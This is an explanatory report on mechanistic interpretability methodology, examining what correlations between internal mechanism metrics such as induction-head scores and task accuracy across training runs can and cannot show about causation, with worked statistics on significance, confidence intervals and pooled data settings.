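# Correlating internal mechanism metrics with task accuracy across training runs: what correlation can and cannot show about causal mechanisms

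## What is measured, and three causal questions it might answer

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network, as well as its outputs, to learn how it computes those outputs. Most of this work analyzes a single trained network, but another method compares many. Researchers train the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only the random starting point or the training data. In each network, they measure how strongly some internal mechanism is present and how well the network does a task, then calculate whether the two measurements rise and fall together.

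Much of the evidence concerns one mechanism in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found components in two-layer transformers that continue a pattern from earlier in the input, and named them induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a network's ability to improve at a task from the text in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). They supported this in small networks by removing heads and observing that the ability shrank, but for large networks they had mainly correlations, which they warned might have another explanation.

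### Runs, seeds and data variations

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, one batch of data at a time, to improve the network's predictions. A run is one complete training of a network. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the training data. Changing only the seed produces a different network.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides fifty such runs by extending the Pythia family of language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The code, settings and training corpus stayed fixed. On the four tasks where every size beat chance, only two of the fifty runs finished more than two standard deviations from the average accuracy for their size, and both had gone through sudden spikes in training error. Runs of similar accuracy still gave different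 answers. On individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This steadiness is a problem for correlation, which needs runs that differ. If every run scores 81%, no mechanism metric can correlate with accuracy. One remedy is data variation, which means deliberately changing the training data between runs. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers to label images and separately increased the number of image classes and the number of possible labels. Each change delayed when the network learned the task.

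### Attention heads, circuits and the sequence "A 0 B 1 A"

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words. An attention head is the component that carries information from one token to another. At each position, the head gives every token available to it an attention weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. It then copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, because different learned parameters control the two.

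Heads can work together in a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components such as heads, its edges are the information that flows between them, and they jointly contribute to a particular computation.

The induction head belongs to a circuit of this kind, and the task that Singh and colleagues used is a convenient place to watch it. Each of their sequences shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network must supply its label. With letters for the characters and digits for the labels, one such sequence is "A 0 B 1 A", and the right answer is 0. Because the labels are random in every sequence, memorising which label belongs to which character is no help, and the network has to retrieve the answer from the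 prompt. It can do so in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies into each position a record of the token just before it. Position 2, which holds the label 0, now also carries the information that A came before it. Position 4 carries the same kind of record for B.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 compares the current token, A, with those records. Position 2 matches, so most of the attention goes there.
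3. The head copies the label at position 2 to the output, which makes 0 the likeliest answer.

A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this, because each head scores an earlier token by that token's own content, without information about what preceded it. In the two-layer networks of Singh and colleagues, with five possible labels, accuracy first stayed at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between the two labels in the prompt. It then rose abruptly to 99.99%, and the induction heads formed during that rise.

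### Turning a mechanism into a number

A mechanism metric is a number computed from a network's internals that is meant to measure how strongly a given mechanism is present. For this task Singh and colleagues used induction strength: the attention from the final token to the correct label, minus the attention from the final token to the incorrect one. Write A(i→j) for the attention weight that a head at position i places on position j. On "A 0 B 1 A" the formula is

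induction strength = A(5→2) − A(5→4)

If a head places 0.7 of its attention on position 2, 0.1 on position 4 and the remaining 0.2 elsewhere, its induction strength is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A head that always attends to the wrong label scores −1. A head scores 0 if it splits its attention evenly between the labels or ignores both, so the score doesn't distinguish these two behaviors.

Ordinary text has no "correct label", so for language models researchers mostly use a prefix-matching score instead. They feed the network a string of s random tokens and then the same string again. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to whatever followed the current token the first time round. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the score as the average attention that lands on the right spot:

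prefix-matching score = [A(s+1→2) + A(s+2→3) + … + A(2s−1→s)] / (s − 1)

If s = 3, the input is "p q r p q". The second p, at position 4, should attend to the first q, at position 2, and the second q, at position 5, should attend to r, at position 3. The score is the average of A(4→2) and A(5→3), which lies between 0 and 1. The tokens are random because, as Olsson and colleagues explain, a head could attend to a plausible next word in real text without doing induction.

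Studies compute the score differently, so a score of 0.6 in one paper is not quite equivalent to 0.6 in another. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten such sequences. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeated 50 tokens once, averaged over a thousand sequences and normalised by the total attention.

A larger gap between metric and mechanism is that both formulas above measure only attention. Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to attend to the right token and to make that token more likely. Şahin and colleagues found that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in a one-billion-parameter language model made the correct token less likely. In a second model, trained in a way that discouraged copying, six of the top ten did. A researcher with only the scores would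 have counted all of these heads as signs of induction.

Induction strength has a different weakness because it is measured on the same task as accuracy. If a network answers by copying whatever label its heads attend to, attention to the right label largely determines whether the answer is right, so some correlation with accuracy is nearly guaranteed. The prefix-matching score has less of this problem because it is measured on random strings.

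Each head in a network has its own score, so the researcher must also decide whether a run's single value will be the highest score, the average, or the number of heads that score above some threshold. These can rank the same runs differently. For example, a network with one very strong head may rank above a network with a dozen middling ones by highest score but below it by average.

### A table of runs, and Pearson's r

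Each row of the data set is one run, with its seed, data setting, metric and accuracy. The six runs below are invented. They share the same training data and differ only in seed. The last three columns show the arithmetic for the correlation.

| Run | Seed | Classes in training data | Metric (x) | Accuracy (y) | x − 0.55 | y − 0.70 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0.0525 |
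| 2 | 12 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.60 | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.0250 |
| 3 | 13 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.58 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 14 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 15 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0250 |
| 6 | 16 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.0770 |

Each row in the data is one finished run. Olsson and colleagues mostly tracked induction heads and in-context learning over the course of training, so their data points are successive snapshots of each network. Many properties of a network change as it trains, so two of them can correlate across snapshots even if they are unrelated. Comparing finished runs removes that source of correlation.

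The Pearson correlation, r, is a number from −1 to 1 that says how closely two measured quantities follow a straight line. Its formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, here 0.55 and 0.70, and Σ means "add up over all runs". The products in the last column are positive when a run is above average on both quantities or below average on both. They sum to 0.188. The squared deviations of the metric sum to 0.375 and those of accuracy to 0.1078. The denominator is the square root of 0.375 × 0.1078, about 0.201, and r = 0.188 / 0.201, or about 0.94.

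Squaring r gives about 0.87, so the best-fitting straight line accounts for about 87% of the variation in accuracy among these six runs. The other 13% is scatter around the line. Much of it comes from run 3, which scored 0.58, while the line predicts an accuracy of about 0.67.

The r² of 0.87 measures how closely metric and accuracy follow a straight line across the six runs. It does not measure the share of the network's performance that the mechanism produces, so it does not imply that removing the mechanism would reduce accuracy by 87%. Swapping metric and accuracy leaves r unchanged, so r cannot show which of them influences the other, if either does. The correlation also does not depend on how large the accuracy differences are. If every difference were ten times smaller, so that the six runs spanned only 0.685 to 0.722, r would still be 0.94. It does depend on which runs are included.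 Without runs 1 and 6 it falls to 0.86, and with so few runs the uncertainty around either figure is wide.

### Three meanings of "this mechanism drives performance"

A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.94 may well conclude that the mechanism "drives performance". That phrase can mean at least three things, which require different evidence.

- Use: does the finished network use the mechanism to produce its answers?
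- Amount: would a run with more of the mechanism have been more accurate?
- Formation: did the mechanism's formation bring about the learning of the task?

The question of use is whether a particular trained network relies on a mechanism. The standard test is ablation, which removes or neutralises a component to see how the output changes. Olsson and colleagues set an attention head's output to zero and likened this to knocking out a gene. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the output with its average over many prompts, which disturbs the rest of the network less.

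A scatter plot of runs seems to support the claim about amount more directly than the other two. That claim is also the vaguest, because "more of the mechanism" doesn't specify how the mechanism was increased. A different seed, richer data and direct edits to the weights might each raise the metric by 0.2 but have quite different effects on accuracy.

The question about formation is whether the network would have learned the task anyway, or learned it later, if something had stopped the mechanism from forming. Answering it requires intervening during training, by changing the mechanism or the pressure to learn it. Ablating a head after training cannot answer it, because the learning is already over.

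*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Pearson's r measures association. Ablations and training-time interventions are at the intervention level, and the counterfactual level covers whether a particular run would have scored higher with more of the mechanism.

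All three answers can be "no" while r remains high if a common cause influences both the metric and accuracy without either affecting the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest a possible common cause in which the network learns at a certain moment to combine its layers, and this may make induction heads possible along with other, separate sources of in-context learning.

The answers can also conflict. The small networks of Singh and colleagues had several induction heads in their second layer. With only the strongest head switched on, accuracy was 98%, so this head could do nearly the whole task. Yet removing it from the full network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker heads made up for the loss. An experimenter who removed the induction heads one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered, even though the network plainly used them.

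The same researchers then trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each still reached near-perfect accuracy on its training data, but later than the full network did, so the extra heads sped up learning without really improving final accuracy. Induction strength and accuracy would probably correlate very well across such runs if a researcher stopped them midway, when some had learned the task and others had not. By the end of training, every accuracy would be close to 100%, leaving almost no variation to correlate with induction strength.

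In larger language models, the use and formation questions have different answers. Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion weights, on tasks where the prompt gives ten worked examples and then a new case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly encode the task shown in the examples. Few heads belong to both groups, but the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. When the researchers ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion weights fell no more than when they ablated random heads, so these models, once trained, hardly needed the induction heads for these tasks.

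However, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training, and no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a network learn the more complex mechanism that later replaces it. If so, induction heads would help the network learn the ability but contribute very little to it once training is finished.

Şahin and colleagues tested that idea by training a billion-weight model without rewarding it for predicting tokens that an induction head could have copied. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in the altered model. On 34 tasks whose answers cannot in general be copied from the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals, the altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%.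 This sort of learning evidently did not require many induction heads to appear abruptly. But some prefix matching remained in the altered model, so induction heads may still play a smaller role in how this learning develops.

Any answer about whether a model uses a mechanism also depends on the task and on how performance is scored. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by this measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in their models with more than 345 million weights.

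A mechanism can predict a behaviour and still work against it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports attention patterns that predict which networks in a population will follow a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar inputs, but causal analysis suggests that these same patterns suppress the rule. In an older example, researchers thought that neurons responding to a single class of input were key to understanding how networks work. *Position* (2026) recounts that later studies found these neurons damaged performance and were left over from early training.

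## The case for inferring mechanisms from correlations across runs

Some researchers treat correlations as good evidence about which mechanism produces an ability. They argue that if a mechanism and an ability vary together across dozens of separately trained networks, chance is a poor explanation, and the simplest alternative is that the mechanism produces the ability. Olsson and colleagues made this argument about induction heads. They compared their approach to neuroscience, in which researchers learn what a part of the brain does partly by watching it develop.

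Correlating metrics with accuracy across runs has some practical advantages over ablation. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, but they could still score the heads in them. Ablation can also miss a mechanism that has backups, like the induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small networks, while a metric computed on the intact network still detects it. A pattern that holds across many runs is also less likely to be a quirk of one network.

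In its full form the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose at least two mechanisms that could explain the ability, and define a metric for each.
2. Train many networks, changing the seed, the training data or both.
3. In each finished network, measure accuracy and every metric, then calculate r between each metric and accuracy.
4. Favor the mechanism whose metric tracks accuracy best, and check that this metric does not also track accuracy on tasks where the mechanism should be irrelevant.

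The rival in step 1 matters because a metric can correlate with accuracy just because it correlates with the metric for the real mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt made this objection to earlier work on induction heads, which had not accounted for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads.

### Coincidence in time

Much of this work follows the example of Olsson and colleagues, who tracked 34 transformers through training and found that in-context learning developed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before that window, the models predicted the 500th token of a text better than the 50th by less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. Afterwards the advantage was about 0.4 nats, so a model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot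 form induction heads, never developed much in-context learning.

The researchers checked some other explanations. No training settings were scheduled to change in that window, and small models trained on different text went through the same transition. They also compared predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the transition. Afterward, a model was better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. But it was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley". Induction heads would cause exactly this mistake, so it is more persuasive evidence than the timing alone.

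Timing is most useful for ruling out mechanisms as the original cause of an ability, since a mechanism that appears well after the ability cannot have produced it. Timing is much weaker evidence for confirming a cause, because anything else that forms in the same window is also a candidate. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of training for their large models, and they noted that this makes a coincidence less surprising.

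Repeating the observation with another seed adds little evidence of a causal link if the training setup fixes when both the mechanism and the ability appear, because they would then appear together whether or not one causes the other. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps regardless of seed, and a curve based on the training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in their peak strength. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly reports that batch size and context length predict when induction heads emerge, with little difference between three seeds.

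A better test is to move the mechanism and see whether the ability moves too. Olsson and colleagues did this by changing the architecture. When a head decides where to attend, it compares the current token with a vector called a key at each earlier position. They let each head blend the key at position j with the one before it:

new key at j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j − 1

The head learns the number α, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the key for the label 0 can now include information about the A before it. A single head can therefore find the label that followed A without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

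If induction heads were responsible for most in-context learning, this change should let one-layer models acquire it and deeper models acquire it sooner, and both happened. Because the researchers made the change themselves, this is stronger evidence about formation than the original coincidence. However, blending keys makes it easier to compute anything that depends on the preceding token, so the experiment does not isolate induction heads. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for the improvement, and that large models might have other mechanisms too.

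The table shows how "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. MLP layers, which process each token separately, are a standard part of language models, but researchers sometimes leave them out to make a network easier to analyze.

| Evidence | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
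|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence in time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Change of architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| All evidence together | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The case for large models therefore rested partly on their similarity to small ones. All the models with more than one layer went through the same transition, and Olsson and colleagues asked where a difference in mechanism could lie. It may lie in tasks with worked examples in the prompt, where Yin and Steinhardt later found that larger models relied little on their induction heads.

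A more recent study, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), matches the timing of mechanisms and abilities in finer detail. It uses a 12-layer transformer, with one head per layer, trained on two tasks that involve following a trail of one to four hops. In the number task, each number gives how many positions to step back. In the letter task, each token is a pair of letters, and the second letter matches the first letter of the next pair to visit.

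The researchers gave each head two rival scores, based on what happens to its attention when two earlier tokens swap places. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to position 3 and 0.1 to position 6. If those weights stay put after the swap, the head is positional: it attends to places. If the weights follow the tokens and become 0.1 and 0.8, the head is symbolic: it attends to particular symbols. The scores use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. For this swap, the purely positional head gets a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of

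(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) / (0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.65 ≈ 0.25

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 on both, so both scores start high in an untrained network. Urrutia and colleagues call a head "pure" once one score has settled high and the other low.

Accuracy on both tasks reached its maximum only once the heads were pure. The number task required both positional and symbolic heads, and the network learned one-hop problems first and longer trails later, as positional heads emerged one after another. The letter task required only symbolic heads, and the network learned all four trail lengths almost together, when the last symbolic head appeared in layer 11. A common cause could still explain this pattern, but it would have to produce staggered gains in one task and a single jump in the other, both coinciding with the appearance of the relevant heads.

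Urrutia and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in the results than in the abstract. In the abstract, they write that learning "is associated with" the emergence of pure heads, but in the results they write that heads "must be" pure for accuracy to peak. Timing in a network cannot establish that necessity. They support it better with their mathematical proofs that a purely symbolic head cannot perform the basic step of the number task and that a purely positional head cannot perform the basic step of the letter task.

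Their analysis also led to the prediction that accuracy would hold up better on longer inputs for the letter task than for the number task. In an idealized positional head, the gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores is at most 2π²/n² for a sequence of n tokens. This bound is about 0.07 at 17 tokens, the length used in training, and only 0.002 at 100. Symbolic heads do not have this limit. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% on sequences of up to 850 tokens, while the network for the number task could barely handle longer sequences. This is good evidence that the account of the two mechanisms is at least partly right, although the comparison is between different tasks and not between two mechanisms for the same task.

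### Covariation across seeds

When finished runs differ only in seed, neither the amount of training nor the choice of data can explain why one run is more accurate than another. Comparing these runs can therefore help show whether a stronger mechanism goes with higher accuracy. Singh and colleagues correlated induction strength with accuracy across seeds, and *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* extends the approach to 270 models.

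Changing the seed changes the starting point of every component in the network, so a run with a strong induction head may differ from the others in many other ways. Accuracy also often varies too little across seeds. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with five seeds for each setting, and the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was generally below three percentage points.

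Tests on unfamiliar inputs can bring out much larger differences between runs. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Training on addition alone did not teach the networks to add longer numbers. But when the researchers also trained them on related tasks with up to 32 digits, such as subtraction, some of the networks could add numbers of that length too. This effect, which they call length generalization transfer, varied a lot between five seeds trained on the same data. But the researchers looked for the mechanism by comparing successive snapshots of training, not by comparing seeds.

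### Covariation across data settings

Huang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to label a new case after seeing eight labelled examples, and reported Pearson correlations for several named mechanisms. Across runs, they varied the training data as well as the seed, changing the number of classes, how often a class recurred in a prompt, how much its members differed, and how much more common some classes were than others. At test time, the classes were new or their labels had been shuffled, so memorized labels didn't help.

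In a first stage, every example was a single vector of artificial data. In a second stage, each example paired two vectors of different kinds, in the way that a caption accompanies an image. Huang and colleagues computed four main metrics:

- Previous-token strength is the average attention that tokens give to the token just before them.
- Induction strength is the average attention from the final token to the labels of examples in its own class. Unlike Singh and colleagues' version, it does not subtract attention to wrong labels.
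- Label attention is the total attention from the final token to all labels in the prompt, right or wrong.
- Context-label accuracy is how often the network answers with any label from the prompt. It describes the network's output rather than its internals.

Their correlations with accuracy were as follows.

| Metric | Layer | r, one kind of data | r, two kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token strength | 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
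| Previous-token strength | 2 | −0.10 | −0.02 (probably) |
| Induction strength | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Induction strength | 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Label attention | 1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Label attention | 2 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Context-label accuracy | – | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The value marked "probably" comes from an appendix that lists previous-token strength in layer 1 twice, at 0.58 and −0.02. The second entry most likely belongs to layer 2.

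Huang and colleagues conclude that learning in the first stage "is driven by" the basic mechanisms of an induction circuit. They describe the new ranking in the second stage as "a shift in [in-context learning's] primary driver". On their account, the network can already copy from the previous token by then and mainly has to learn to match the new kind of data.

This account is plausible, but "driver" is a strong claim to base on these correlations. Huang and colleagues do not report how many runs went into each correlation, so a reader cannot tell whether the difference between 0.72 and 0.61 is larger than chance would produce. They also calculated r over seeds and data settings together, and since accuracy varied so little between seeds, r must mostly reflect differences between data settings. On the question of amount, the correlations therefore show only whether richer data that strengthens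 the mechanism also raises accuracy. The same data can have other effects, however. Huang and colleagues found that training on more classes discourages networks from memorizing labels, which could raise accuracy on new classes because less memorization would interfere.

Combining metrics predicted accuracy much better than using any single one. Huang and colleagues fitted a random forest, a statistical model that can capture thresholds and curves, to some of the first-stage runs and tested it on the rest. Using only previous-token strength in layer 1 and induction strength in layer 2, it accounted for about 91% of the variation in accuracy. A circuit that needs both parts would produce this pattern, because a high score for one part is a poor predictor of accuracy if the other part is missing.

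### Specificity

A high correlation between one metric and accuracy is more informative if metrics for other plausible mechanisms have low correlations. When a network trains well, many internal metrics may improve together, and all of them would then correlate with accuracy. Low correlations for the other metrics help to rule this out and narrow down which mechanism the trained network could be using, though only among the candidates that researchers measured.

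The most convincing evidence in Huang and colleagues' results that the correlations are specific comes from comparing layers. Previous-token strength correlated with accuracy at 0.72 in the first layer and −0.10 in the second, while induction strength correlated at 0.06 in the first and 0.61 in the second. Each measure correlated strongly with accuracy only in the layer where the induction circuit requires the behavior it measures, and a general improvement in the networks would not readily produce that pattern.

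Metrics can also be too similar to separate by ranking alone. In the second stage, label attention in layer 2 correlated with accuracy at 0.56, but it correlated with induction strength in the same layer at 0.84. Huang and colleagues inferred that label attention does not drive accuracy independently. Partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after removing their straight-line relationship with a third, supports them. Their three published figures are enough to calculate it:

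[0.56 − 0.84 × 0.70] / √[(1 − 0.84²) × (1 − 0.70²)] ≈ −0.07

Partial correlations separate the two metrics more clearly than their raw correlations with accuracy, which are fairly close at 0.56 for label attention and 0.70 for induction strength. Controlling for induction strength removes almost all of the correlation between label attention and accuracy, while induction strength keeps a partial correlation of about 0.51 after controlling for label attention.

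One of the study's other comparisons is less secure. In the second stage, each label follows a pair of vectors, so a network might learn to copy from two positions back. Huang and colleagues report that the metric for this two-step copying has a negligible correlation with accuracy, and conclude that the network keeps its original one-step copying. But in their appendix, the two-step metric in layer 1 has a correlation of 0.48, not far below the 0.58 for one-step copying. If 0.48 is correct, the correlations provide little basis for choosing between the two mechanisms.

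A rival metric can also score low even when it measures something the task requires. The correlation score for context-label accuracy fell from 0.65 in the first stage to 0.02 in the second. Huang and colleagues explain that nearly all the networks now answered with a label from the prompt nearly all the time, so the metric barely varied between runs. A network that stopped doing this would fail the task, since the correct label is always in the prompt. Step 4 of the procedure would therefore discard a requirement of the task because nearly every run had met it.

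Huang and colleagues accepted that correlation does not imply causation, so they also ran ablations. In the second-stage networks, accuracy fell from 97% to 20% when they disabled the strongest previous-token head, and to 6% when they disabled the strongest induction head. The correlations had therefore identified heads that the finished networks use. The ablations do not show that either head drove learning in the first stage, or that what drove learning later changed.

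Cai and colleagues tested two competing metrics of whether a pair of tasks shares a circuit. The first adds up the differences between where the heads attend during each task. For the second, they ablated each of the network's 36 heads in turn and recorded how much accuracy dropped on each task, which gave a map of the heads each task depends on. The metric is the average difference between the two maps. They compared both metrics with the generalization gap, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far accuracy on the main task falls short of accuracy on the longer, related one.

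On arithmetic, both metrics tracked the gap. As the tasks came to use more similar attention and more of the same heads, the network did better on long additions. On string tasks, such as copying or reversing text, only the ablation maps tracked the gap. Cai and colleagues concluded that shared use of heads is a better sign of shared function than similar attention is. They describe the result cautiously, as "initial mechanistic evidence" that transfer "correlates with" the reuse of heads.

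The usual objection to comparing snapshots of one network has less force here, because accuracy on the longer additions rose and fell repeatedly instead of improving steadily. However, if a network already fails at the main task, ablating a head cannot reduce its accuracy much further, so the ablation map for that task will be nearly blank and will differ from the related task's map. If the ablation tests included lengths at which the network sometimes failed, the metric would correlate with the gap to some extent whether or not the tasks shared a circuit.

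### Control tasks

A control task is a task where the proposed mechanism should make no difference. If the metric tracks accuracy there too, it probably reflects something more general, such as how well training has gone. Cai and colleagues paired addition with a task that has the same format but only requires copying the first number. Training on longer inputs in this task did not help networks add longer numbers, and neither metric tracked the generalization gap.

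The theory predicts this result, which counts against the idea that the metrics track the gap between any two tasks. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because without transfer the gap may have stayed large throughout training, leaving little variation for the metrics to correlate with. A stronger control would be a task on which accuracy varies about as much as on the main task, but for unrelated reasons.

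Huang and colleagues could have used memorization as a control of this kind, because they also measured how well each network remembered the labels of classes from its training data, and an induction circuit should not help with that. But they report correlations only for in-context accuracy. The comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because data settings that improved in-context learning tended to weaken memorization. This could create a negative correlation between induction strength and memorization even if neither affected the other. Comparing runs that share a data setting and differ only in seed would avoid that problem, provided their accuracies differed enough.

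## Small samples, pooled groups and shared trends

A researcher has to establish that a mechanism metric correlates with accuracy before interpreting the correlation. Whether they can depends on how many runs there are and what counts as a run. Forty snapshots of one network count as one run, and fifty runs spread over ten data settings may carry little more information than ten runs.

### How many runs a correlation needs

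With only a few runs, r can be high by luck. Researchers usually guard against this with a significance test. A correlation is significant at the 5% level if unrelated quantities would produce an r at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. For n runs, the smallest significant r is

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is the cutoff from a standard statistical table, Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With eight runs, t is 2.447 and r must reach 0.71.

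A test gives only a yes or a no, so an interval is more useful. The statistician Ronald Fisher's method takes three steps:

1. Convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], because the sampling error of z is close to a bell curve.
2. Add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3).
3. Convert both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1).

For the six invented runs in the first table of this report, r was 0.94. That gives a z of about 1.70 and a margin of 1.96 / √3, or 1.13. The interval for z runs from 0.57 to 2.83, which converts back to correlations from about 0.51 to 0.99. The correlation is significant, but the true value could be moderate or nearly perfect.

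| Runs | Smallest significant r | 95% interval if r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.45 to 0.85 |

Huang et al. and Cai et al. both used five seeds per setting, which is too few to show much about correlation across seeds within one setting. Even the ten seeds per size in *PolyPythias* would reveal only strong correlations.

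In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) compared the highest induction score of any head in each of eight small language models with how much the model gained from context. Spearman's correlation, which uses ranks instead of values, was 0.57 (p = 0.139), so unrelated quantities would give a correlation at least this strong about 14% of the time. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.91, so the data fit a weak negative relationship about as well as a very strong positive one. The eight models are also not independent, since models from the same family share a tokenizer, among other things. Saldaña Ulloa reasonably calls the trend "suggestive".

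In three of the models, ablating the top induction head damaged copying from context more than ablating any of 24 random heads did, so the lack of a significant correlation isn't evidence that the heads have no effect. The same paper also reports a correlation of −0.68 across six models between how many bits a model needs to encode text and how well it does on tests of everyday reasoning. With only six models, a correlation must reach 0.81 in absolute value to be significant. Saldaña Ulloa had set out to show that compression and reasoning can vary independently, and withdrew the claim.

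The remedy is more runs, and researchers can easily estimate in advance how many they need. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 independent runs, and the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. That many runs is feasible for small transformers but mostly not for language models with billions of weights.

Comparing two correlations takes far more runs than testing one. Huang and colleagues reported correlations of 0.72 for previous-token strength and 0.61 for induction strength. If these came from two separate sets of runs, each set would need about 200 runs for the difference to be significant. Measuring both metrics on the same runs can reduce that number, but a ranking based on a few dozen runs could easily reverse in a new set of runs.

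In very large samples, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. With 270 networks, as in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, an r of 0.12 would be significant even though it accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The size of r and its confidence interval then matter more than the p-value.

### Runs from different data settings

The formulas above assume that every run is an independent draw from one population. Runs from several data settings break that assumption. In this invented example, the researcher trains three networks on few classes and three on many.

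| Data setting | Metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Few classes | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 |
| Many classes | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 |

Within each setting, accuracy drops by 0.02 whenever the metric rises by 0.1, so r is exactly −1. Over all six runs together, the products of the deviations sum to 0.352 and

r = 0.352 / √(0.58 × 0.2416) ≈ 0.94

Differences between the averages of the two settings contribute 0.360 to the sum of 0.352, and differences among runs in the same setting contribute −0.008. The pooled correlation therefore almost entirely reflects the difference between the two data settings. Fisher's interval does not show this, because its formula uses only r and n. The interval is about 0.54 to 0.99, similar to the one for the six runs that differed only in seed.

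Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) met this problem with far more data in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They studied steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behavior. To find out which metrics indicate a good steering vector, they simulated activity in which they knew the true direction. They generated 20 data sets for each of 300 configurations and correlated several metrics with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one.

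Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions a cloud of points occupies. Its pooled rank correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.44 to −0.41), but the median correlation within single configurations was 0.006. The association came entirely from differences between configurations, so having 6,000 data points only made a misleading figure more precise. By contrast, a signal-to-noise metric had a pooled correlation of 0.91 and a median of 0.92 within configurations. These results came from simulations, but pooled and within-configuration correlations can be compared in the same way for training runs.

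In real language models, the correlation between intrinsic dimension and how well steering worked also varied with the kind of data. For one 12-billion-parameter model, it was 0.30 overall, but −0.13 on datasets about personas, 0.50 on those about safety and 0.45 on those about truthfulness.

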